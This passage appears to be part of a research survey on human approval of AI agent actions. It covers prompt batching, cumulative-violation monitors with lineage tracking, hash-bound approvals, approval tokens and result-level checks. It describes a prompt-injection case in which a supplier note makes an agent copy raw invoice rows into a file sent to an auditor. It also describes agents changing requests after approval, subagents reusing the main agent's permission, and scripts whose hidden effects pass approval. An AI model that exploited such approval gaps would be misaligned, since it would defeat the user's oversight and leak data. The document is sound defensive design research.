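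### Asking separately about only some effects

A harness could give each irreversible or external effect its own prompt and group the rest. Suppose one of each action's five effects is irreversible or external. The person then sees 40 prompts, 20 for these effects and 20 for the groups of four, all among the first 50. The result depends on how often the harmful effect gets its own prompt. The table assumes that *q* is the same for groups of four and groups of five.

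| Design | Prompts | Refused if *q* = 0.25 | Refused if *q* = 0.5 | Refused if *q* = 0.8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bundle everything | 20 | 4.3% | 8.5% | 13.6% |
| Split everything | 100 | 11% | 11% | 11% |
| Separate prompts for irreversible or external effects, harm equally likely anywhere | 40 | 6.8% | 10.2% | 14.3% |
| The same, harm always irreversible or external | 40 | 17% | 17% | 17% |

The harms people most want to prevent, such as leaked data, deleted databases and mistaken emails, are mostly irreversible or external. If harm were instead spread evenly across effects, the selective design would do only slightly better than bundling. When *q* is 0.5, the selective design does better than full splitting if at least 30% of harmful effects get their own prompt.

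Such prompts might be rare. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) estimates that 0.8% of nearly a million tool calls by its customers' agents were irreversible. At that rate, about one in seven sessions of 20 actions would contain an irreversible one. But the 0.8% figure leaves out reversible external effects, and Anthropic's model classified each call in isolation, so a call that starts a release script may look reversible unless someone opens the script.

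A harness could instead ask separately about "risky" effects, but reviewers may disagree about which ones those are. Turan had a model label the 125 actions as three different reviewers. The pragmatic reviewer called 87 safe, and the cautious one only 45. These reviewers were simulated, but real ones probably disagree too. It is easier to settle whether a sent email can be recalled.

*PegasusAI Studio* (2026) describes a scientific computing system that decides whether an agent needs approval mainly by location. By default, its agents can read files and edit the user's project and data folders without asking, but they must ask before writing elsewhere in the user's home folder or submitting a workflow. One reason is that a write outside the project could change the agent's own permission settings. Such a change is local and easy to reverse, but it can remove all later prompts, so it should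 get its own prompt too. *Shall We Approve?* similarly tells its reviewing model to assess changes to security controls separately from other effects.

### How often to ask during a long task

*AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (2026) argues that people need to supervise agents during the work, because people miss errors when they review only the finished output. But checking every step can take longer than doing the task. *When Should Users Check?* (Zhou, Roy and colleagues, 2025) presents a model that schedules the checks. If an agent gets each step right 90% of the time, it has a 35% chance of completing ten steps without an error. The model weighs the time each check takes against the time a person would need to find a mistake later and wait while the agent repeats the work. It then works backwards from the last step to find the fastest schedule.

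Checks therefore cluster where the agent is likely to fail. In a five-step example, the first two steps each succeed 70% of the time and the others 85% to 90%. After step 1, the best schedule has checks after steps 2, 3 and 5.

Zhou and colleagues tested such schedules with 48 people, who supervised simulated agents that shopped online, edited images and played a cooking game. Checking along the way cut the average task time by 13.54%, from 265 seconds with a single check at the end to 229 seconds. The reduction was about 29% when the agent made its mistake early, but the extra checks added 4.5% to the time when it made the mistake late. Each check was also 38% quicker, because people only had to consider the most recent steps, and 81% of participants preferred this design.

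These results support grouping routine steps and checking more often where an agent tends to fail. But the model measures only time, and it assumes that the agent can repeat a step after a mistake. In the study, people checked what the agent had already done. That would be too late for 2,400 emails, because irreversible actions have to be checked before the agent takes them. Zhou and colleagues suggest that future systems should require checks for high-stakes actions, however reliable the agent is.

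### Effects that exist only in combination

Splitting has another drawback that the calculation leaves out. Separate prompts can hide effects that result from several actions together. *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a user who asks an agent to reconcile supplier invoices and send an outside auditor "summary totals only". A note from a supplier contains hidden instructions, and the agent follows them by copying the raw invoice rows into `report.csv`. It then asks to send `report.csv` to the auditor.

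Sending the file breaks the user's rule because of what the agent put in it earlier, but nothing in this last request looks wrong. The agent is allowed to send email, the auditor is an approved recipient and the file has an ordinary name. If the agent asked separately to read the invoices, write the file and send it, a person would probably approve all three requests.

Hossain and colleagues call this a cumulative violation. A local violation, such as sending a file to a forbidden address, is visible in the request itself. Zhou and Zhang (2026) make the related point in *Rethinking Access Control for AI Agents* that permission to read a document does not necessarily include permission to send it to anyone. The agent's choice of method can also matter. Using an online service to prepare a report discloses the records to that service, whereas processing them locally does not.

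To detect cumulative violations, software has to track lineage, the record of which sources each file came from. Let L(*z*) be the set of sources behind a file *z*. When the agent creates a new file *z′* from the files *z*₁ to *z*ₖ, Hossain's monitor applies this rule:

L(*z′*) ⊇ L(*z*₁) ∪ … ∪ L(*z*ₖ)

A new file inherits the sources of every file used to make it. If the agent builds `report.csv` from the invoices and a table of exchange rates, then copies it to `final.csv`, the invoices are still listed as a source of `final.csv`. Copying or renaming a file therefore doesn't hide where its contents came from.

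The rule is deliberately cautious, because the new file inherits a source even if the agent used none of its contents. Wang and colleagues note that strict tracking often marks too many files as sensitive. They describe a research system, PermissiveIFC, that passes on a label only if the data influenced the result. Its labels matched those from strict tracking in at least 85% of cases, and it marked far fewer files unnecessarily.

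This refinement wouldn't help with the invoices, though, because a file of permitted totals and a file of copied rows can both come from the same raw rows. The monitor also has to know whether the agent added the rows up or copied them, so Hossain's version records each operation as well as the files involved.

Before a consequential action, the monitor compares its likely effect with the user's restrictions and gives one of three verdicts:

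- **Unknown**, if the records behind the action are incomplete.
- **Violation**, if the records are complete and the effect would break a restriction.
- **Allowed**, in all other cases.

Missing records never count as evidence of safety. If the agent received `report.csv` from a tool that the monitor doesn't observe, the verdict is "unknown", even if nothing else about the request looks suspicious.

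### Showing the combined effect

Hossain and colleagues built an approval screen called the Cumulative Consent Ledger around four principles:

1. **Restate the user's intent.** The screen quotes the original restriction word for word, so the person doesn't have to remember it.
2. **Show the exact action.** The tool, the file and the recipient come from the monitor's record, not from the agent's description.
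3. **Combine the consequences.** One statement connects the pending action to the earlier steps that matter.
4. **Make every claim easy to check.** Each statement links to the recorded events behind it, and gaps in the record appear as gaps.

In the invoice example, the person reads above the buttons that the agent built the attachment from raw invoice rows and that approval would send it to the auditor. The statement doesn't label this a violation, so the person still has to compare it with the quoted rule. The wording could be clearer, since a file of totals is also built from raw rows. A statement that the file contains, say, 312 individual invoices would be harder to misread.

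To test the screen, the researchers recruited 80 unpaid volunteers through social media and assigned 20 to each of four designs. Each person made 12 decisions, six of them about harmful requests, for a total of 960 decisions.

| What the person saw | Harmful requests approved | Harmless requests approved | Median time |
|---|---|---|---|
| A short description | 55.0% | 91.7% | 16.3 s |
| The exact inputs to the tool as well | 43.3% | 90.0% | 23.4 s |
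| The user's restriction and a full log in time order as well | 32.5% | 87.5% | 38.6 s |
| The same facts, organised in the Ledger | 24.2% | 85.8% | 33.2 s |

Most of the improvement came from giving people more information. The first three designs account for 22.5 percentage points of the 30.8-point fall in harmful approvals. The Ledger contained the same facts as the log, so comparing the two tests only how the screen organised them. After adjustment for differences between people and scenarios, the Ledger reduced harmful approvals by an estimated 7.9 points, but the 95% interval was from a reduction of 19.7 points to an increase of 3.8. The Ledger probably helped, but the study is too small to rule out no benefit.

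Approvals of harmless requests also fell by about six points from the first design to the last, so some of the extra refusals may reflect general caution. But people understood the requests better, answering 57.1% of comprehension questions correctly with the short description, 76.7% with the log and 81.7% with the Ledger.

The Ledger did no better than the log on violations that depended on a chain of several steps. People approved 7 of 30 such requests with each design. Hossain and colleagues suggest that a single sentence may compress these cases too much, and that a small diagram of the chain might work better.

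At the study's median times, 20 Ledger screens would take about 11 minutes and 100 short prompts about 27. Developers in the middle of their work would probably spend less time on either, but one informative prompt for each action may still take less time than splitting the approval across five short prompts. The informative prompt can also show effects that no step has on its own.

### What the monitor catches

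The volunteers saw correct statements of the consequences, but a real monitor has to infer them. In a separate test with 120 harmful requests, Hossain's monitor identified 107 (89.2%), missed seven and returned "unknown" for six. It found 95% of the local violations and 86% of the cumulative ones. Among 120 harmless requests, it gave five false alarms and returned "unknown" twice.

The researchers also let the monitor block actions without asking anyone. Two small open models, Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen3 8B, each attempted 120 tasks that contained an attack. Without blocking, they carried out a forbidden effect in 52 and 58 of the tasks. When the monitor blocked both violations and unknowns, they did so in 6 and 7. With that blocking, the number of harmless tasks completed, out of 120, fell from 104 to 100 for Llama and from 110 to 106 for Qwen.

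The full monitor found 86% of cumulative violations. It found 60% without the links between files and 20% without any memory of earlier steps. Without the user's own restriction to compare against, it found 37.5% and gave three times as many false alarms. General warnings about sensitive data were therefore a poor substitute, and the monitor depends on users to state their restrictions.

The tests are small and artificial. The 120 attack tasks were five repetitions of 24 scenarios, and the monitor normally had a complete record of what the agent did. When the researchers removed part of that record, the monitor found only 63.8% of cumulative violations. Blocking every unknown then reduced the share of harmless tasks completed to 76.7%.

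Hossain and colleagues suggest sending unknowns to a person and stating what is missing. But a note such as "unknown: no record of how this file was made" helps only if the person knows or can find out how the file was made.

### When harm is rare

Half of the requests in the Ledger study were harmful, a far larger share than in ordinary use. If the share were 1% and people approved at the same rates as in the study, then out of 10,000 requests, people with the Ledger would stop about 31 more harmful ones than people with the short description. They would also refuse about 580 more harmless ones, or 19 for each additional harmful request they stopped. People with the Ledger made more correct decisions in the study (81% against 68%), but with 1% harmful requests they would make fewer (86% against 91%).

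Whether this is worthwhile depends on the harm prevented. Nineteen unnecessary refusals are worth accepting to prevent a leak of customer data, but hard to justify for preventing a badly named file. The Ledger therefore makes more sense for irreversible or external actions than for every command.

The rates would probably change too. After weeks of harmless requests, people might stop reading the combined statement, and the 24.2% rate would then rise. Hossain and colleagues recommend testing the design with different shares of harmful requests.

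### When a clearer display misleads

A clear summary can also make people more confident when they are wrong. Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues studied this with Magentic-UI, a Microsoft Research agent that browses the web and shows each of its steps (*Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight*, 2026). In an early session, one participant ordered a pizza with two side dishes. The agent's log listed three items in the cart, and the participant believed it, although the browser showed only two.

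The researchers then designed a screen that listed the task's requirements and the agent's assumptions. Each requirement had a mark showing whether the agent had met it and a link to the evidence. Twelve employees of a large technology company used both this screen and the original to judge whether the agent's answers were correct.

| | Original screen | New screen |
|---|---|---|
| Correct judgements | 72.9% | 77.1% |
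| Time to answer when they recognised a wrong answer | 271 s | 230 s |
| Confidence when they accepted a wrong answer (1 to 7) | 3.6 | 4.8 |

People became faster, but their accuracy barely changed, and they were more confident in the wrong answers they accepted. With only 12 participants, these differences are uncertain, and the interval for the time saving includes zero. The increase in confidence is plausible because the marks followed the agent's own reasoning, so a requirement the agent had wrongly counted as met got a green tick. Several participants justified a wrong judgement by saying the agent's process looked reasonable.

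*Looks Fine to Me* (2026) found a similar problem among 36 people overseeing agents. Participants ran tests and inspected the results, but often didn't produce the one piece of evidence that would have revealed a hidden defect. Their confidence stayed about the same across tasks, although the share of defects they found varied a lot.

The Ledger avoids one cause of false confidence because its statements come from recorded events instead of the agent's account. People's stated confidence also matched their results better with the Ledger than with the log. The Brier score, which is the average squared gap between a person's confidence and whether they were right, was 0.143 with the Ledger and 0.164 with the log (lower is better). But this score also improves when people make fewer mistakes, and it doesn't show how confident they were when wrong.

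Hossain and colleagues acknowledge that a confident but wrong summary could make people rely on it too much, and they propose a study with deliberately wrong summaries. Until someone runs that study, a harness should avoid green ticks and words such as "safe", and should state what it couldn't check. A link to the evidence helps only people who open it, so the most important facts should be in the approval prompt.

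### A prompt that allows partial approval

The most common approval prompts in Wang and colleagues' survey let people answer yes or no and have the product remember the answer. LangChain, a toolkit for building agents, also lets people edit an action's inputs before approving it. If a command took a list of addresses, someone could shorten the list to email fewer people. But the release script's only input is the version number, so no edit can remove the emails.

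Partial approval needs a list of effects that people can accept or refuse separately. *AID-Guard* (2026) describes such a design, in which a model may draft the list but the draft has no authority. A trusted screen shows every field that would give the agent authority, and the user approves specific effects and their limits. For example, a user could approve an announcement to at most 2,400 addresses instead of approving "send email".

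Suppose the developer typed "release version 2.0", and the harness has read the release script. Instead of "Run the release script for version 2.0", the prompt could look like this:

> **You asked:** "release version 2.0"
>
> **The agent wants to run:** `./release.sh 2.0`, which has five steps. Choose which ones to run.

| Selected? | Effect | Can you undo it? | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yes | Push 14 commits to the team's shared repository | Mostly | Line 8 |
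| Yes | Publish version 2.0 in the public registry, where anyone can download it | Hardly | Line 12 |
| No | Email up to 2,400 subscribers, now or at a time you choose (requires publication) | No | Line 19 |
| No | Delete the database `test_old` on this computer (no backup found) | No | Line 27 |
| No | Push and publish again every night at 2:00 | You can cancel the schedule, but hardly withdraw what it has published | Line 31 |

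> **Combined effect:** The nightly job would publish whatever is in this project at 2:00, including unfinished work, without asking again.
>
> **Not known:** Whether the push starts other jobs on the server, and whether anyone still uses `test_old`.
>
> **Run selected steps** · **Run nothing** · **Tell the agent what to change**

The rows follow the test for separate decisions proposed earlier, so the developer can't select the emails without also selecting the publication, and downloads by strangers have no separate row.

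The first two steps are selected by default because they are what "release" normally means, so a developer who clicks without reading gets roughly what they would have expected from the old prompt, without the emails, the deletion or the nightly job. The prompt has no "select all" button because one click on it would restore the original bundle.

If the developer approves only some of a script's effects, the harness can't run the whole script. The script's author could add an option to skip steps, or the agent could run the selected steps as separate commands. The second approach often works without changing the script, but the harness has to check that the commands' effects match the rows the developer selected. A refusal also has to apply outside the script. If the developer leaves the emails unselected, the agent shouldn't send them through a connected mail app instead.

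In the splitting calculation, this counts as one prompt, but a person may read the fifth row less carefully than the first. The harness could put the steps nobody asked for at the top, although developers might then find it harder to follow the script's order. The prompt also takes perhaps half a minute to read. This is reasonable for a monthly release, but not for `npm test`, which a developer may run dozens of times a day and which usually changes nothing that matters.

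## How can an approval be tied to what then runs?

A developer who selects only the push and the publication relies on the harness to run those two steps and nothing else. Even a single action can change after a person approves it and before it runs. Suppose a person approves an email to Anna Berg, a colleague. Because the agent paused for the answer, the model writes the request again, this time with the address of Anna Berger, a customer. The prompt was accurate and the person read it carefully, but if the harness recorded only that they approved "send email", the message goes to the customer.

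The simplest remedy is to prevent the model from rewriting the request after approval. *Agent-First Tool API* (2026) describes a system that saves the complete call, including the tool and all its inputs, when it asks for approval. If the human approves, the system continues from the saved copy.

Many toolkits for building agents don't guarantee that the action that runs is the one the person approved. Kodathala, Pollishetty and Cargill (2026), in *Approve What, Exactly?*, examined ten of them. Of the eight approval mechanisms they could test for this, three ran only what the person had approved, four could run something else, and one was safe unless someone altered its stored data. Developers can add the missing checks themselves, so finished products may do better.

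A saved request can also become outdated. If a person approves a refund at noon and a colleague issues the same refund at one, running the saved request at two pays the customer twice. *LEANGUARD* (2026) therefore ties a confirmation to the exact proposal and the version of the data behind it, and lets the agent use that confirmation only once.

### What you see is what you sign

The Ethereum Foundation's slogan for wallets comes from an older principle in digital signatures. Someone who signs a contract on a computer sees the text on a screen, but the software signs the data in the file, and the two may differ. The principle, "what you see is what you sign", requires them to match. Some banks and hardware wallet makers apply it by sending the details straight to a trusted display, so that software on the computer can't alter them.

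European payment rules have a similar requirement, called *dynamic linking*. Kodathala and colleagues explain that the code authorising a remote payment must be linked to the amount and the payee. The payer must see both, and changing either invalidates the code. For example, a code for paying a plumber €200 can't authorise paying the plumber €2,000 or paying someone else €200.

An amount and a payee describe most of a payment, but an email has a recipient, a subject, a text and perhaps an attachment. In simulations by Kodathala and colleagues, 20% of attacks succeeded when the approval prompt showed only the payee and amount, and 6% when it showed every input. The approver was a program with assumed error rates, so the percentages don't predict how human approvers would do.

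### Weng's four conditions

Weng applies the signature principle to agents and calls the result *consent integrity*. Let *A* be the action and *R(A)* the version of it that the person sees. Consent integrity has four conditions, and Weng's prototype implements only some of what they need:

| Condition | What it requires | In Weng's prototype |
|---|---|---|
| Truthful rendering | Trusted software outside the agent produces *R(A)* from *A* itself, not from the agent's description | Implemented, but assumes that every action passes through this software |
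| Faithfulness | *R(A)* includes the effects that matter for security, such as network connections, use of credentials and irreversible deletion | Implemented as far as the analyser can understand the action |
| Trusted path | The person sees *R(A)* and answers through a channel that the agent can't alter, cover or answer itself | Assumed |
| Binding to execution | No other action runs under the consent given for *R(A)* | Implemented, but assumes that the agent has no way around the check |

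Researchers have shown that attackers can falsify approval prompts that an agent writes, so Weng has separate software write them. Agents are still harder to protect than hardware wallets, because a wallet can decode the fixed data it receives, while the software watching an agent may see only a low-level command and have to work out what it means.

No analyser can explain every program, so no system can fully meet the faithfulness condition. Weng therefore defines a weaker, achievable version. The prompt must show every security-relevant fact that the analyser can reliably extract, and must label as uninspectable or high-risk anything the analyser can't classify. The other three conditions stay the same. A system that meets this standard may fail to explain an action, but it never presents a dangerous action as harmless. Weng's prototype doesn't meet even this weaker standard, since it let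 10% of the misuse commands through without a prompt.

Consent integrity also covers fewer effects than a developer might care about. The 2,400 emails could appear in *R(A)* as a connection to a mail service, which is accurate but doesn't help someone who wants to hold the emails until Monday. Weng leaves open whether people understand a truthful prompt.

Irshad, Mughees and colleagues (2026), in *The Verifiable Action Card*, built a browser version that includes the display Weng only assumes. The browser reads the recipient, amount and destination from the form the agent is about to submit. It shows them in its own frame, where the web page can't change them, and checks the action again just before sending it. In tests with 24 scenarios, attacks on five models succeeded 68% to 100% of the time without this protection and never with it. The agents completed 78% of legitimate tasks. The tests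 show that the browser supplied the right facts, but because software played the part of the person, they don't show whether people would read those facts.

Truthful prompts also seem to help automatic reviewers. Kodathala and colleagues tested 15 language models on requests, some of which differed from what the user wanted. The models refused 30% of these mismatched requests when given the agent's description, and 98% when given a prompt made from the request itself. With the second kind of prompt, they also refused 16% of the harmless requests, up from none with the agent's description. Most of these mistaken refusals were caused by placeholder text in the test emails, and the rate would have been 2% without the refusals it caused.

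### Binding by hash

A hash, the short code that some wallets display for data they can't explain, is also a convenient way to compare two actions. Let *H* be the function that computes it. Binding then takes four steps:

1. The harness writes the action *A* in a standard form, so that the same action always produces the same text.
2. It computes *H(A)* and stores the result with the approval.
3. When the agent asks to run an action *A′*, the harness computes *H(A′)*.
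4. If the two hashes are equal, the action runs. Otherwise the harness refuses or asks the person again.

Anna Berger's address produces a different hash from Anna Berg's, so the harness stops the email. The method assumes that nobody can find two different actions with the same hash. Weng tried three substitutions, and the prototype blocked all of them. Weng presents this as a check that the code works rather than as a research finding.

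If the standard form kept differences in capital letters, an email to the same address could need a second approval, and if it left out a field, two emails that differed only in that field would share a hash. Kodathala and colleagues' system writes email addresses in lower case, turns file locations into full paths and rejects any input that the tool's definition doesn't list. The person's phone then signs the hash so that an outsider can later verify the approval. In their simulations, changed requests always went through when the approval named only a session, and never when it was tied to the request. The "effect" in their paper's title, which uses the term "effect binding", is the request with its inputs, not what happens after the tool runs.

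The phone itself made no measurable difference compared with a trusted prompt on the agent's computer. The experiments didn't include tampering with the computer's display, so they couldn't measure any advantage a separate screen might have had in a case like the Bybit theft.

An exact hash doesn't work for standing permissions, because a person who clicks "don't ask again" approves commands that nobody has written yet. Kodathala and colleagues let people allow similar requests within signed limits. The amount can vary up to a cap and the text up to a maximum length, but recipients and file locations stay fixed. In their simulations, this option reduced successful misuse of a permission from 20% to zero when the approver usually noticed changes. For an approver who approved without reading 30% of the time, misuse rose from 30% to 70%, because each careless approval also covered later requests.

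### The Approval Token

Wang's Approval Token also records who may use an approval and for how long. It has seven fields:

| Field | What it records | Example from the git test |
|---|---|---|
| Principal | The person who gave permission | The developer |
| Agent | The main agent or a particular subagent | The main agent |
| Session | The conversation in which the person approved | This morning's session |
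| Tool | The tool that the agent may use | The shell |
| Arguments | A hash of the approved inputs | The hash for the commit |
| Scope | The text or pattern of the permission | `git commit -m "wip"` |
| Expiry | When the permission ends | One hour later |

The token combines them into one code:

token = *H*ₖ(principal, agent, session, tool, *H*(arguments), scope, expiry)

*H*ₖ is a keyed hash, which only software with the secret key *k* can compute. With an ordinary hash, the agent could make its own tokens. Before each call, a checking program looks for a permission whose scope covers the command, computes the hash from the call's details and searches for a matching token that hasn't expired. If it finds no matching token, it blocks the call.

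A rule such as `npm run test *` doesn't give the token a specific command to hash, so Wang fills the arguments field with the text of the rule, both when creating the token and when checking it. The token then ties the rule to a person, an agent, a session and a time, but the rule still allows the same commands.

An early version had no fields for the agent or the session. It would have produced the same code for the main agent and a subagent, so the subagent could have used the main agent's approval. The prototype still doesn't fully protect the secret key from the agent. A product would have to keep the key under a separate account or in special hardware.

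### What the token stopped

Wang had recorded every tool call in the earlier tests of Claude Code, so software could replay 118 runs and find which calls the token would have blocked.

| Gap | Runs with the gap, no token | Runs with the gap, token |
|---|---|---|
| Delegation: a subagent used the main agent's permission | 18 of 19 | 0 of 19 |
| Temporal: a rule from a simulated earlier session took effect | 20 of 20 | 0 of 20 |
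| Scope: an approved test command read another file | 20 of 20 | 20 of 20 |
| Argument: an approved commit included the scratch notes | 9 of 20 | 8 of 20 |
| Semantic: the description omitted the file's name | 2 of 20 | 2 of 20 |
| Tool: the agent reached the network through the shell | 0 of 19 | 0 of 19 |

The token stopped every case in which a subagent used the main agent's approval. It also stopped every temporal case, but Claude Code's saved rules don't record a session, so Wang had to invent the earlier session. The replay therefore shows that the token rejects a session that doesn't match, but not how it would handle a real approval that someone gives on Monday and the agent uses on Tuesday.

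A replay also can't show what an agent does after a refusal, so Wang ran three new sessions for each of these two gaps. The token blocked the call in all six, and none of the agents finished its task. Some users want their permissions to carry over and would see this as a fault. With the token, they would have to approve each subagent and session separately, unless the harness let them extend a permission on purpose. Wang didn't test whether the token can allow wanted reuse while blocking the rest.

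The token did not address the scope gap and changed the outcome of only one argument run. In that run, the agent had added `&& git status` to the approved commit, and the token required the exact text. It blocked the command because of this harmless addition, so the notes stayed out of the commit only by luck. In a live test, the checking program blocked five of the agent's six commands, including harmless ones that only displayed changes, but allowed the approved commit, which included the notes.

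### Why a check on the command can't see the difference

The approved commit reads the same with or without the hook that adds the notes. The hook is part of σ, the machine's state, which none of the token's seven fields describes.

*Agent Approval Laundering* proves that no rule can solve this with the same information. Suppose the agent issues the same commit with the same approval record in two projects, only one of which has the hook. A perfect rule would allow the commit in the project without the hook and refuse it in the other. But a rule that uses only the record must allow the commit with the same probability *p* in both, so it is right with probability *p* in the project without the hook and 1 − *p* in the project with it. These add up to 1, so the rule can't be certain to be right in both. If such hooks are rare, always allowing the commit is right nearly every time, but it is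 wrong whenever the hook is present.

A harness could store hashes of the project's hooks and scripts with the approval and request approval again if they change. This would help when a colleague adds a step to `npm test` after someone has clicked "don't ask again". But Wang points out that it would have caught none of the measured cases, because the hook or script was already there when the approval began. To catch those, someone has to examine what the existing files will do before the person approves.

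*Agent Approval Laundering* tests software that reads the project's configuration, predicts which of six kinds of effect a command will have, and stores the prediction in the approval record before the person decides. Across 17 workflows, the number of effects missing from the records fell from 10 to 3. However, the accompanying policy required extra approval in nearly every workflow, even though nine of the 17 had no effects beyond what the command alone suggested. The kinds are also broad, so "changes files" describes the git commit with or without the notes.

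### Approving the result instead of the command

A system can avoid having to predict an action's result by producing the result first, holding it back, and making that same result permanent after approval. Caper does this on a single computer. In the git case, it could run the commit in a snapshot and report that the commit contained the notes. If the person approved, the project would keep that same commit.

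Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Approved Actions*, apply the idea mainly to databases. Their system, EffectMatch, uses transactions, which let a database hold a group of changes until it either saves or discards all of them. Suppose someone approves changing invoice 4711 from "pending" to "paid". The approved changes are

*P* = {invoice 4711: pending → paid}

The agent's command succeeds, but an automatic rule in the database also adds a notification. The actual changes are

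*E* = {invoice 4711: pending → paid; new notification for 4711}

EffectMatch saves the transaction only if its record of the changes is complete and *E* = *P*. Here it discards both changes, and the invoice stays pending. This is stricter than Wang's condition that the effects stay within what the grant permits, because EffectMatch also rejects a result that is missing an approved change.

In three database tasks, the researchers introduced hidden extra changes, missing rows and wrong values. A rule that checked only the submitted command let all 27 faulty results through. EffectMatch stopped all of them and saved all nine correct results. In 12 business tasks, such as customer support, it stopped all 117 faulty results and kept all 36 correct ones. It also made no errors on a larger set of 206 tasks, but the approved changes in that set came from earlier correct runs, so it tests only whether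 the software can compare two lists. Whether anyone can write the right list beforehand remains untested there.

Writing that list of approved changes is the hard part. In the smaller sets, the researchers worked it out by hand from each task's rules. A developer who types "release version 2.0" won't write one, but if the prompt allows partial approval, the rows they select could serve as a rough list. Caper doesn't need a list because its reviewer sees the result before deciding.

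Waiting for a person causes another difficulty because EffectMatch locks the database tables involved until it saves or discards the changes. This is fine when software compares two lists, but if the changes had to wait for a person's review, colleagues couldn't update those tables in the meantime. Releasing the locks would let the data change, and the person might then approve a result that no longer fits the current data.

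### Where approving the result stops working

A result that has left the machine is usually too late to hold back. Zhang and colleagues distinguish three situations:

| What the service allows | Control before the effect | Control afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| The system can hold the change and inspect it | Compare the actual changes with the approved ones, then save or discard them | Confirm that the save went through |
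| The system can't hold the change, but it controls every request and can prevent duplicates | Build the request from the approved changes | Read the result back and stop later steps if it is wrong |
| The system has neither kind of control | Limit the request | Check whatever evidence the service provides, with no way to undo the effect |

With a local database, the approval can cover the result itself, but with most outside services it covers only the request. Any hidden effect on the service's side is discovered afterwards, if at all. A harness may also be unable to determine whether a request succeeded. If the mail service accepts the 2,400 emails but its reply gets lost, retrying could send them all twice. EffectMatch records such an outcome as uncertain and stops the steps that depend on it.

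Caper's limit is the network connection. Downloads can be safe to allow, because whatever arrives stays in the snapshot and disappears if the reviewer blocks the command. But if the harness tests a release script with the network off, it has to run the script again to upload anything. *Shall We Approve?* warns that a program may behave differently when run again, for example because it depends on the time or on chance. The published result could then differ from the test result the person approved.

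A queue that holds back outside effects, as in *Cordon*, would solve this for the emails. After approval, the harness could release exactly the messages it had shown.

The nightly job is harder still, because it publishes whatever the project contains at 2:00. The harness could tie the approval to a hash of the project's current files, but almost any work during the day would change the hash. The job would then have to wait for a new approval, probably until someone arrived in the morning.
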